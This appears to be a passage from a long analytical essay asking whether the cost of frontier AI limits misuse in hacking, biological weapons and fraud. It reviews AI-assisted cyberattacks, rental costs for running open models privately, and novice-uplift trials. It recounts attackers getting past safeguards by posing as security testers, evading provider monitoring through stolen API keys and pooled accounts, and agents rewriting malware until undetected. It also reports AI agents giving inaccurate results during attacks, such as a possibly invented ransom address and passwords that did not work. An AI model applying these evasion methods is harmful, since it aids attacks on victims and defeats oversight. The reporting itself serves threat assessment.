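The result on Zero Energy fits the idea that leaders keep their lead. In December 2026, a criminal with the best open model could attack many small, poorly monitored companies, but one with OpenAI's newest model without safeguards could probably attack much harder targets. A criminal who only downloads models would have to wait until an open model caught up, which at the recent pace would happen in the first half of 2027.

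### What it takes to run such a model

K3 and K3.1 Pro each have 2.8 trillion parameters. At four bits (half a byte) each, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes, which the chips running the model have to hold in fast memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone fill 18 of them. In practice an operator would use 24, or three standard servers of eight, because the model also needs memory for the text it is processing.

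Renting 24 H100s costs $48 an hour, or about $35,000 for a 30-day month, at the price of $2 an hour per chip used in the estimate for Grok 4. Running the model at eight bits per parameter, which preserves more precision, would take about 40 chips and cost about $58,000 a month.

Set against RAND's budgets for different attackers, the cheaper arrangement looks like this:

| Attacker | Budget for one operation | Time on 24 rented H100s |
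|---|---|---|
| Amateur | $1,000 | 21 hours |
| Professional hacker | $10,000 | 9 days |
| Organised criminal group | $1 million | 2.4 years |

Most amateurs therefore can't afford to run the strongest open model privately, and a professional working alone would struggle to. An organised group can afford it easily. LockBit's leader allegedly received $100 million, which is a fifth of the cost of Grok 4's final training run but would have rented 24 chips for over two centuries.

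Besides money, splitting a model across three servers takes fast connections between them and someone who knows how to set them up. One of Saxe's readers made this point in reply to the essay and suggested that it might explain why more criminals had not taken up DeepSeek's V4 models. The reader added that paying a company to host the model is easier but brings back the risk that someone is watching.

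Criminals who accept that risk pay almost nothing. Moonshot charges $2 for each million tokens that K3.1 Pro reads and $10 for each million it writes. AISI used the model through a paid service of this kind and got no refusals. The host could still keep records, but a police force in Europe or America might struggle to get them from a company in China.

Saxe's black market would offer a middle way. K3 suits shared hosting because it activates only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters, less than 4%, for each token. It needs a lot of memory but much less calculation than its size implies, so one set of chips can serve several customers at once. If 100 criminals shared the 24 H100s, each would pay about $350 a month plus the host's profit. They would have to trust the host, who could rob or blackmail them or be an undercover police officer.

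Smaller models cost less to run. Saxe puts GLM-5.2 at eight chips, which would cost about $11,500 a month at $2 an hour each, although H200s usually rent for more than H100s. The cost of a given ability should also fall. *The Price of Progress* finds that the price of reaching a fixed score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming has fallen by a factor of five to ten each year. At that rate, a bill of $35,000 a month would fall to between $3,500 and $7,000 within a year, which a lone professional could afford.

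However, the newest open models are not always cheaper than closed ones. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) found that K3 cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8 on a test of long office tasks, and took almost an hour per task. A criminal who chooses K3 over a closed model may be paying extra for privacy and a lack of refusals.

### Whether free release will last

Criminals who wait for open models depend on companies continuing to give away models that are expensive to build. Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, so a Chinese ban on releases would slow the supply, but it would not end it because companies elsewhere also publish theirs. OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, and the French company Mistral has published weights since 2023. When CAISI tested the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, gpt-oss beat it on one set of hacking exercises,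 by 49.5% to 40%, and lost on another, by 42.2% to 50.5%. In the month after its release, K2 Thinking was downloaded less than 5% as often as gpt-oss had been at the same stage.

Rising training costs might lead developers to stop publishing their models' weights. Once the weights are public, every cloud business can sell the same model without having paid to train it. Losing those sales hurts more when training is more expensive, and a developer that has to repay investors may decide that the publicity is no longer worth the lost revenue. Moonshot already charges as much for K3.1 Pro as OpenAI does for GPT-6.1 Sol, a closed model, so it appears to be trying to earn substantial revenue from its own service.

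Moonshot has found ways to do so without keeping the weights private. It sold access to K3.1 Pro for up to 12 days before the weights were due and had planned an 11-day gap for K3. It also wrote its own licence for K3.1 Pro, according to the download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. A developer can use such a licence to demand payment from large hosting companies, which have lawyers and a reputation to protect, but criminals would ignore it. If costs keep rising, developers may lengthen the paid period before they stop publishing weights altogether. A six-month delay would roughly double the present lag.

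Followers also pay less than leaders, which makes it easier for them to be generous. A company five months behind the frontier pays about 65% of what the leader paid if the cost of a given ability halves every eight months, and about 42% if it halves every four. Distillation may lower the cost further. K3.1 Pro probably cost even less to make, because Moonshot trained K3 further instead of starting again.

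Some companies gain from free models however much the models cost to build. A chip maker sells more chips when more people run their own models, and a cloud company rents out more servers. The smaller Chinese developers have the motives that Webster describes. Releases would continue as long as even one of these companies kept publishing strong models.

Free release therefore seems likely to continue for at least another generation of models, perhaps with longer delays. If it ended, criminals who wanted newer models without stealing or renting them would have to wait until they could afford to train their own, which would take years instead of months. The cost of building would then protect the public as defenders of premise 3 hope, but only from newer models, because criminals would keep K3.1 Pro and everything else already published.

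## What criminals and state hackers have done with AI so far

The cost argument's first premise is that the worst misuse of AI requires a frontier model. Since August 2025, AI companies and security researchers have described enough real attacks to show which models the attackers used, how they got them and what damage the attacks did.

### Criminals working alone

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes one person who used Claude to extort money from organisations in several countries. The attacker had accounts on Anthropic's service and worked through Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run programs. The attacker got past Claude's safeguards partly by posing as a contracted security tester. Claude searched for vulnerable networks, collected passwords, moved through the victims' systems and disguised malicious programs as Microsoft tools. It then used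 the stolen financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes.

The attacks may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000 in bitcoin. Anthropic banned the accounts but did not say how much the victims paid.

The low-skilled hacker Uren cites gained less from a similar number of break-ins. Researchers at OALABS, a company that analyses malware, recovered more than 1,000 recorded sessions from a server where this person ran Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), the attacker often typed only vague requests. Claude then looked for weaknesses, wrote the code to exploit them and collected the data. The logs contain no sign that the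 attacker made any money.

The attacker used someone else's installation of Claude instead of signing up. OALABS' report, *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, traces the installation to a web developer who had used it for months to design websites. Someone broke into the developer's server on 2 February 2026 and copied everything on it to another machine two weeks later. The logs are unusually good evidence because they record what the attacker typed and because OALABS didn't make either model.

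In July 2026, the security company Sysdig described a third case, JadePuffer, in which a single hacker used AI agents to automate most of a ransomware attack, including the negotiation with the victim. Axios reports that the AI took 31 seconds to rewrite its exploit code and continue. But an analyst at another company, Expel, noticed that the model may have invented the bitcoin address for the ransom and that the attack had irreversibly scrambled the victim's data. If the victim had paid, the money might not have reached the hacker, and the data would still have been lost.

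Some attackers who use AI have political aims rather than financial ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks that spring. The activist used Claude through stolen accounts for a month and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. In one theft, the activist took about 140,000 records, which included people's political opinions. With Claude's help, the activist also found and exploited a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the widely used website software, and built a dark-web search engine for looking up people linked to a political movement by name. Anthropic judges that a campaign like this would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

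### Criminal groups

Groups that already knew how to make money from stolen data used Claude to steal more. Anthropic investigated several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing companies' data and threatening to publish it. They took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. They also reached an airline's systems holding the records of tens of millions of passengers.

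Another affiliate broke into a software supplier and used that access to take data from about 200 of its customers. It also collected login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In one attack, the group went from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reports that a different group of prominent criminal hackers had a zero-day in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems and planned to use it to attack many targets at once. The flaw let anyone with a valid password skip the second login check. Google told the software's maker and may have stopped the attack before it began. No harm is known to have followed.

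This was the first zero-day exploit that Google believed criminals had developed with AI. Google doesn't know which model they used, but it doesn't think it was Gemini. Its evidence of AI use is the exploit's code, which had a tidy, textbook-like layout, explanatory comments and an invented severity score. That is better evidence that a model wrote the exploit than that a model found the flaw. Google has high confidence that a model did both, partly because the flaw was a mistake in the program's logic, which language models can spot by reading the code but older scanning tools tend to miss.

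By September, Google was describing faster attacks. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports on a suspected profit-seeking attacker who had broken into one organisation's cloud systems. The attacker used an AI coding chatbot and a set of written instructions to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of credentials in less than six hours.

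### The market for access

Many of these attackers avoided paying for a commercial model by using stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use a model and bill the key's owner. Anthropic found that some criminal groups now steal only these keys. They sell them through brokers to resellers, who offer discounted access until each key runs out or its owner cancels it.

A thief can sell a stolen key, or use it to get free computing and make their activity look like the owner's. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports that another group, which Google calls UNC6780, collects logins for AI tools and sells them to other criminals. Google also found a server set up to manage more than 23,800 stolen credentials, including keys for AI services.

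Other users open their own accounts in bulk. In May, Google described software that registers accounts automatically. It also described relays that pool many Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts behind a single address. Pooling spreads the cost and makes it harder for a provider to see what any one person is doing.

Buyers in this market often don't get what they pay for. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap access to a model it falsely claimed was Claude, and its software stole customers' Anthropic logins. Another product, Xanthorox, ran on several commercial products, including Gemini, although it was advertised as a custom AI that ran privately on its seller's machines, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*. ThreatDown found that most "criminal AI" on sale also runs on commercial products. A security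 executive told Axios that underground markets also sell "homegrown" models, but the Xanthorox case is a reason to doubt that label.

A stolen key gives criminals only what its owner could already use. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The attacker tried more than a dozen ways in, and all failed. The attempt is evidence that at least one criminal thought a newer model was worth a lot of effort.

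### State hackers as customers

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it had detected in mid-September. The attackers wanted secrets rather than ransoms and were not those behind the August extortion case, though news accounts sometimes merge the two. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had tried to break into about 30 organisations worldwide.

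Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The hackers chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude Code searched for weaknesses, broke in and sorted the stolen data. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded. Some of the passwords Claude reported obtaining didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results.

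These hackers worked for China, whose companies train some of the world's best models, but they used Claude, an American one. Every request went through Anthropic's servers, and the company eventually noticed the hackers and banned them. They may have thought Claude was better than Chinese models by enough to justify that risk, or they may have found it convenient. Either way, China's ability to train its own models played no known part in the best-documented AI espionage campaign of 2025.

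Anthropic's September 2026 cases include a Russian-speaking operator whose methods match Midnight Blizzard's, a group that Western governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The operator targeted more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts, and took more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority. The operator also used DarkSword, the iPhone kit that several other groups had adopted.

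The group's main gain from AI was speed. Security companies normally slow spies down by learning to recognise their malware, which forces the spies to write new versions by hand. This group had AI agents check whether security products had detected its tools and rewrite the tools until they were no longer detected.

A third operation is harder to classify. Chinese-speaking hackers, probably based in the city of Changsha, targeted about 50 organisations and collected material that matched the interests of Chinese intelligence. Anthropic calls this espionage, but it didn't identify a government employer, and two of the hackers were undergraduates. They had Claude search for flaws in network equipment and security software around the clock. One of their automated searches produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, though a model's list of suspected flaws usually includes false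 alarms.

Google has found state hackers from several countries using Gemini, mostly for more routine work. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* describes an Iranian group that used Gemini to research targets and translate deceptive messages. A North Korean group has used AI throughout its cryptocurrency thefts. Some state hackers also avoid the subscription fee. Google saw one group linked to China testing a script that opens premium AI accounts and immediately cancels them. It saw another pooling its accounts through the same kind of relay that criminals use.

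A few groups have started to move away from rented AI services. SiliconANGLE reports that Google suspects a Chinese espionage group, UNC6508, of running open-weight models inside cloud systems it had hacked. This would prevent AI companies from seeing the group's requests and leave the owners of the hacked systems to pay for the computing.

Google's view of how much AI does by itself in attacks changed between September and November. In September, Google had seen no fully autonomous attacks on real targets, and one Chinese group that tried to automate the early stages of a break-in had got no further than building the software. On 30 October, Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) warned of "machine-speed intrusions" by attackers using automated tools designed for security testing. On 16 November, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) said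 that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived". The November announcement also promotes Google's security products, so the September and October findings are better guides to what attackers had done.

### What the companies cannot see

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic and Google, and each has a full view only of its own service. Anthropic says it chose its cases for being notable rather than typical. Both companies sell AI, and Google also sells protection against the attacks it describes.

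The biggest gap in the evidence is the use of downloaded models, which their developers can't monitor. Closed models would therefore dominate the published cases even if many attackers had already switched to downloaded ones. The Expel analyst who told Axios in July that hackers still preferred Claude and ChatGPT was describing the period before Kimi K3.1 Pro. His evidence also included hackers' forum discussions, which may not reflect what the most careful hackers do.

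Careful attackers are also less likely to be caught. OALABS learned about the 14 break-ins because someone left the logs on a server, and Google recognised the AI-written zero-day partly from the comments left in it. A more competent group would have deleted both. The record therefore probably makes AI-assisted attackers look clumsier and more dependent on American companies than they are.

### How strong a model the attacks needed

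The 2025 cases give premise 1 some support. The extortionist and the Chinese spies both used Claude Code when Claude was among the strongest models available, and their attacks depended on a model that could stay on task through a long series of steps. Older models could write deceptive emails or malware but couldn't run most of a break-in.

By 2026, misuse was less closely tied to frontier models. Anthropic found that attackers had used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and that only one case, which involved distillation, used the stronger Fable or Mythos models. Anthropic credits the safeguards on the stronger models. These may well have helped, but the cases also show that attackers could do a lot without the stronger models, including finding new flaws.

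Some malware doesn't require a capable model. Google examined PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program that sends a description of the phone's screen to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smallest and cheapest models, and follows the model's instructions on where to tap. Almost any recent model could do the same job. Google found no apps containing PROMPTSPY in its app store, so few people may have been affected.

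Running a break-in therefore required a frontier model in 2025, but no longer did by the end of 2026. Uren thinks that by June an open model could have done the work behind the 14 break-ins. AISI's tests support this view, since the open model GLM-5.2 roughly matched a Claude model newer than the attacker's on short hacking tasks.

None of the recorded AI cases has caused nearly as much damage as NotPetya, an attack that didn't involve AI. So premise 1 could still be true of attacks that nobody has yet made with AI, such as one on a well-defended power company. Only OpenAI's newest models could take over AISI's hardest cyber range, which suggests that some targets require a frontier model. For the extortion, data theft and espionage on record, premise 1 is false or has stopped being true.

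### Who gains most

CSIS cites CrowdStrike's view that attackers with moderate resources benefit most from AI. The criminal cases fit this view well. The novice in the OALABS case used Claude to break into 14 companies, but apparently didn't know how to make money from the access. The ShinyHunters affiliates already had buyers, a method of extortion and a name that frightens victims. They lacked only the time to attack more companies, and AI did the slowest part of the work for them.

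Anthropic goes further, arguing that AI has "leveled the playing field" between criminals and states, so that they differ mainly in what they want. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) offer some supporting data in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's profile, how much Claude contributed and the actual or potential harm.

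The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. An attacker's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation. What people asked Claude to do was a better indicator of risk. Only 54 of the 832 accounts used it to move between computers inside a victim's network, and their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall.

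This is good evidence that unskilled people now attempt serious attacks, but weaker evidence that they succeed as often as experts. The score measures how worrying an account looked, and Guru and colleagues say it doesn't predict whether an attack would work. They included only accounts with enough detail to analyse, and they accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. The most skilled attackers may also have escaped the ban or not used Claude.

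AI has narrowed the gap between criminals and states far more in technical work than in other areas. A criminal can now write malware nearly as fast as a state hacker, but the Russian group also had advantages that a model doesn't supply: a clear list of targets, people who understood drone technology and a government that could use what the hackers stole.

Britain's NCSC has changed its emphasis as the evidence came in. In January 2024, NCSC expected the least skilled attackers to gain most, though from a low base, and mainly in phishing. It thought AI would give little or no help with moving through a victim's network, which Claude was doing for an extortionist 19 months later. Its newest forecast, NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, looks ahead to 2028. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, an account of a lecture by the agency's chief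 executive, Richard Horne, gives one of its main judgements, about attacks on old technology. The agency's 2026 annual review and its 2025 forecast add others. The table gives the range of probabilities behind each term:

| NCSC judgement | Term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| By 2028, attackers will use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale | Likely | 55–75% |
| AI will make attackers faster and more efficient, and let them work at larger scale | Highly likely | 80–90% |
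| AI will fundamentally change what attackers want | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| By 2027, a divide will open between systems that keep pace with AI threats and a large number that don't | Almost certain | 95–100% |
| By 2027, critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers if defences don't improve | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |

The 2028 judgement is about known flaws rather than zero-days, so it doesn't depend on attackers having the strongest models, and it applies to criminals as well as states. States have been the greater threat to essential services so far. Computer Weekly reports that Horne traced three-quarters of the past year's attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure to hostile states.

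### The sceptics

Some researchers doubt that most criminals need advanced AI. Those who spoke to Axios said criminals have had little incentive to change tactics. Ransomware groups had their record year in 2023, before any model could carry out a break-in, and the scam centres of Southeast Asia grew rich with workers, scripts and telephones. Horne also complains that many serious incidents still happen because organisations neglect basic security.

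Anthropic found that the attacks in its own cases relied on familiar weaknesses, such as stolen passwords and outdated software, and that none depended on an entirely new technique. Fixing those weaknesses would have stopped many of the attacks, whatever model the attacker used.

The sceptics' argument is about which techniques criminals need, but AI has also changed how many victims are worth attacking. Suppose a break-in takes a skilled person a week, costs $3,000 and brings in $2,000 on average. The criminal would lose an average of $1,000 per attack. If an AI agent can do the same work for $100, the attack makes an average profit of $1,900, and so do thousands of others like it. Anthropic expects this to draw criminals towards small organisations that were not worth attacking before. Most of these organisations have weak defences, so a criminal who attacks them has more use for a cheap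 model than for the strongest one.

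## Whether the argument holds for biological weapons and fraud

Most of the evidence against the cost argument comes from hacking, where a model can do much of the work itself because everything it needs is on a computer. AISI estimates that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months in cyber abilities, and it warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from that figure. Biological weapons are harder for a model to help with than hacking because they take physical work that no chatbot can do, while most fraud is easier because it takes far less ability than a break-in.

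### From advice to a weapon

Someone who gets good advice from a model still needs a laboratory, equipment and materials to carry it out, and suppliers and governments watch some of these closely. Living organisms die or become contaminated, and somebody has to notice and know what to do. Much of this skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it through practice and can't fully write it down. One example is judging by eye whether a dish of cells looks healthy. A group can also fail to get a finished agent to its victims.

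GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates the risk of an attack from several factors: the number of people who have both the resources and the intent, their chances of technical and operational success, the chance that an outbreak becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths. If these factors multiply, AI that raised the chance of technical success by 40% would raise the expected harm by 40%. If it also doubled the number of people able to try, the expected harm would be 2.8 times as high. But if any one of the chances is very low, the expected harm stays low even when the AI gives good advice.

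Chemical weapons involve fewer of these difficulties, because a chemical doesn't have to be kept alive. Governments rely more on controlling the ingredients, and the most dangerous nerve agents need some with no ordinary commercial use.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best-known case of a rich private group that tried to make chemical and biological weapons. By the mid-1990s it had thousands of followers, including graduates in chemistry, biology and medicine. Estimates of its wealth ran as high as $1 billion, enough to pay for two training runs like Grok 4's.

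The cult's biological programme tried to use anthrax and botulinum toxin, but neither is known to have killed anyone. *AI and Cheap Weapons*, an essay on how AI might spread dangerous weapons, attributes the failure to a lack of expertise: the cult's anthrax was a harmless strain used for vaccines, and its members could not tell one natural strain of the botulinum bacterium from another.

The cult did kill people with chemical weapons. It released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, killing eight, and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing at least 13 and injuring thousands. It had also built a plant to make sarin by the ton, but never got it working as planned. The sarin used in Tokyo was impure, which kept the death toll down.

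*AI and Cheap Weapons* argues that technical help would have made the cult's weapons "many orders of magnitude more lethal". A competent adviser might well have noticed that the anthrax was harmless. A secretive group can't easily ask an outside scientist to check its work, but it could ask a model running on its own machines. But the essay's estimate assumes that ignorance was the main problem, and the cult had other difficulties that better advice would not have removed. It made the Tokyo sarin in a hurry because it expected a police raid, and it struggled to spread what it made.

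Aum used its money to buy buildings and equipment and hire educated staff, but it still lacked enough practical skill. How much AI would help such a group depends on how much of that skill a model can supply.

### What AI adds at the laboratory bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial on this question. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. Using a harmless virus, they attempted five tasks that together represent building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but no AI, while the other half could use both the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Nobody taught either group the techniques.

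AI made no detectable difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though chance could explain that gap. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

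The models often gave wrong answers when a task required choosing the right genetic material, and the novices couldn't always tell. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what a technique looks like. By the end, the AI users considered AI less helpful than they had in the second week, while those without it had become more confident that it would have helped them.

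The trial is weaker evidence of safety than its headline results suggest. So few people finished that it had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Specialists and expert forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish, so they overestimated both the novices and the models. The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and did not ask participants to combine the tasks into one continuous project. The models it tested are also now more than a year old.

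AI helps much more when the work is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices worked on difficult biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Ten had no scientific background and alternated between using AI and not using it. The other 47 had technical training and could program, and most did a single task, either with or without AI. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts working without AI on three of the four tests that experts had taken.

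Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The sample was small, and participants knew whether they had AI, which may have affected their effort. But flaws in method are unlikely to explain the whole difference between a fourfold gain on written tasks and a 1.4-fold gain in the laboratory. Much of the difference probably comes from the physical work.

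Models have continued to improve. In April 2026, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested early versions of GPT-5.5 and found that they outscored every human expert on its knowledge tests, although results on longer, more practical computer tasks were less conclusive. Nobody has published a laboratory trial of comparable size with models this strong. Laboratories in which AI plans and runs experiments could also reduce the need for skilled workers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, predicts that the physical barrier will weaken as these laboratories mature, and reports early signs that this has begun. However, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) still described laboratory work as a significant constraint.

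### Open models and specialised ones

Open models have been catching up with closed ones in much more than hacking. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best closed models lead open ones by less than a year on well-known AI tests. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) says that open models may already match or beat closed ones in some fields. Neither finding is specific to biology, but if biology follows the same pattern, a group that wants written advice could soon get it from an open model.

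The evidence is clearer that the models differ in what they refuse. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covers 52 models from ten developers. The most cautious refused almost every dangerous request. The best open model refused fewer than half, and users can train those refusals away.

Specialised biological models also weaken the cost argument. They are trained on genetic sequences or protein structures instead of ordinary text, and help scientists predict or design biological molecules. Evo 2, which the US research organisation Arc Institute released in 2025, was among the largest. Its developers used more than 2,000 H100s for several months. At $2 per chip per hour, running 2,000 chips for 90 days would cost about $8.6 million, less than 2% of the cost of Grok 4's final run. Many useful biological models are far smaller. A successful ransomware group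 could afford to train one, so premise 3 fails for this kind of model.

Such a group would still need suitable data and people who understood the results. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, to make the model less useful for harm. NTI expects differences in data to widen the gap between open and proprietary biological models. Even with a perfect design, the group would still have to make and test what it had designed. For now, data and laboratory skill are therefore stronger barriers than the price of training.

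### What a state weapons programme would gain

A state can supply everything Aum lacked, including experienced scientists, secure laboratories and years to work through failures. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for decades without modern AI, so a state doesn't need a frontier model to begin. AI might let it work faster or with fewer people, which would make the programme easier to hide.

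The trials with novices are a poor guide to the size of that gain. Hong and colleagues point out that trained researchers can recognise a wrong answer and ask better questions, so experts may benefit more than beginners. But a government has reasons not to use a biological weapon it makes. A contagious disease could spread to its own people, and an attack traced to the government could start a war.

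A state programme could add to the danger from private attackers even if nobody outside it ever obtained its model, because an insider could misuse what the programme gave them. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory had sent them, though he died before any trial and some experts doubted that the scientific evidence alone was enough to identify him. If the FBI was right, one insider had the skill, equipment and material that Aum could not assemble despite its wealth.

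### Who would want to

Criminal groups, defined here as groups that pursue profit, have little use for a biological weapon. They could not control an epidemic or easily make money from one, and causing one would draw the full attention of many governments. Terrorist groups, cults and individuals who want to kill are more likely to use such a weapon, and most of them are poorer than a leading ransomware group.

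Terrorists already use AI that others have built. For *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) interviewed former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram, who said they had begun using AI years ago. Juelich also cites a November 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office, whose investigators got workable attack plans from four leading chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The plans included bombings and attacks on the power grid, which take much less scientific skill than making a biological weapon. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the main uses.

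Juelich also co-wrote the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026), which examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It ends with nine predictions about the first such attack, each worded so that events could prove it wrong. Co-author Stephen Casper explained the approach in an interview with Pazzanese (2026), *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*. A "major" event is one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Aum's attack on the Tokyo subway, which used no AI, would have passed the casualty threshold.

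Casper predicts that the attackers will probably use either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. Both routes avoid the cost of training, so if the prediction is right, that cost will not have prevented the attack. An attack with a well-protected closed model, or with a model the attackers had trained themselves, would prove the prediction wrong. This test is fair only if someone judges in advance which closed models have poor safeguards, because any closed model used in an attack would look poorly protected afterwards.

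### Fraud needs no frontier model

The cost of frontier AI does nothing to prevent fraud, which is much more common than terrorism. A fraudster mainly needs believable messages, a passable imitation of somebody's voice or face (a deepfake), and a way to collect the money. Cheap models have been good enough at the first two for years. In 2019, thieves reportedly used an imitation of an executive's voice to get about $240,000 from a British energy company. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to fraudsters after a video call with what seemed to be senior colleagues. The State of AI Report also refers to eight-figure corporate losses from deepfakes.

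Running costs are not much of an obstacle either. In AISI's tests, 100 million tokens with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost an estimated $1.19. At that rate, a long conversation using a million tokens would cost about one cent. Even if the real price were a hundred times higher, a criminal could hold a thousand such conversations for about $1,200 and recover the money from a single victim.

Americans reported $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime to the FBI in 2024, a third more than in 2023. About $13.7 billion of that came from fraud, roughly 17 times the ransomware payments that Chainalysis traced worldwide that year. People aged 60 or over lost nearly $5 billion. These totals don't separate fraud that involved AI from other fraud, and they exclude unreported losses.

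The scam centres of Southeast Asia took in tens of billions of dollars a year largely through human labour, so fraud on a huge scale doesn't require AI. AI can replace some of the workers, translate for the rest and make it worthwhile to target people with small savings. A stronger model might sustain a more convincing relationship or a live video call, and so deceive people who are more cautious. But the lack of such a model limits criminals less than banks that stop suspicious payments, the difficulty of laundering what they steal, and targets who check with a relative or colleague before paying.

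### Which obstacle matters most

Hackers attacking well-defended targets are limited mainly by the ability of the models available to them, while amateur hackers are limited mainly by the cost of running the strongest open models. For people who want a biological weapon, the main obstacles are laboratory work and materials, and few people have the motive. Fraudsters have a strong motive, and the other limits cause them little difficulty.

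| Misuse | Model ability | Running cost | Physical means | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Main obstacle against well-defended targets | Obstacle for amateurs who run large models privately | Slight | Common, for profit or espionage |
| Biological weapons | Growing help with planning, modest help so far at the bench | Slight compared with a laboratory | Main obstacle for private groups | Rare, and almost absent among profit-seeking criminals |
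| Fraud | Cheap models are good enough | Slight | Slight, apart from collecting the money | Very common |

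## Which access controls stop which actors

Frontier models cost so much to build that only a few companies own one. Each company can set access controls, the rules and technical checks that determine who may use its model and for what. If anyone could train such a model for $10,000, no company or government could keep track of the owners, and access controls would be impractical.

Most access controls don't stop people who run downloaded or stolen weights, because the controls work only on those who have to pass through them.

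### Limiting a model to chosen partners

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it gave access only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. IAPS reports that the launch partners were mostly large technology companies and that more than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic committed $100 million in usage credits for them and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software. By June, according to TechSpot, about 150 organisations had access and had reported more than 10,000 critical flaws in their own systems.

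On 9 June Anthropic offered the next version in two forms. Glasswing members could move to Mythos 5, while everyone else could buy Fable 5, the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards. ITPro reports that Anthropic also planned to widen access to Mythos through a "more systematic trusted-access program".

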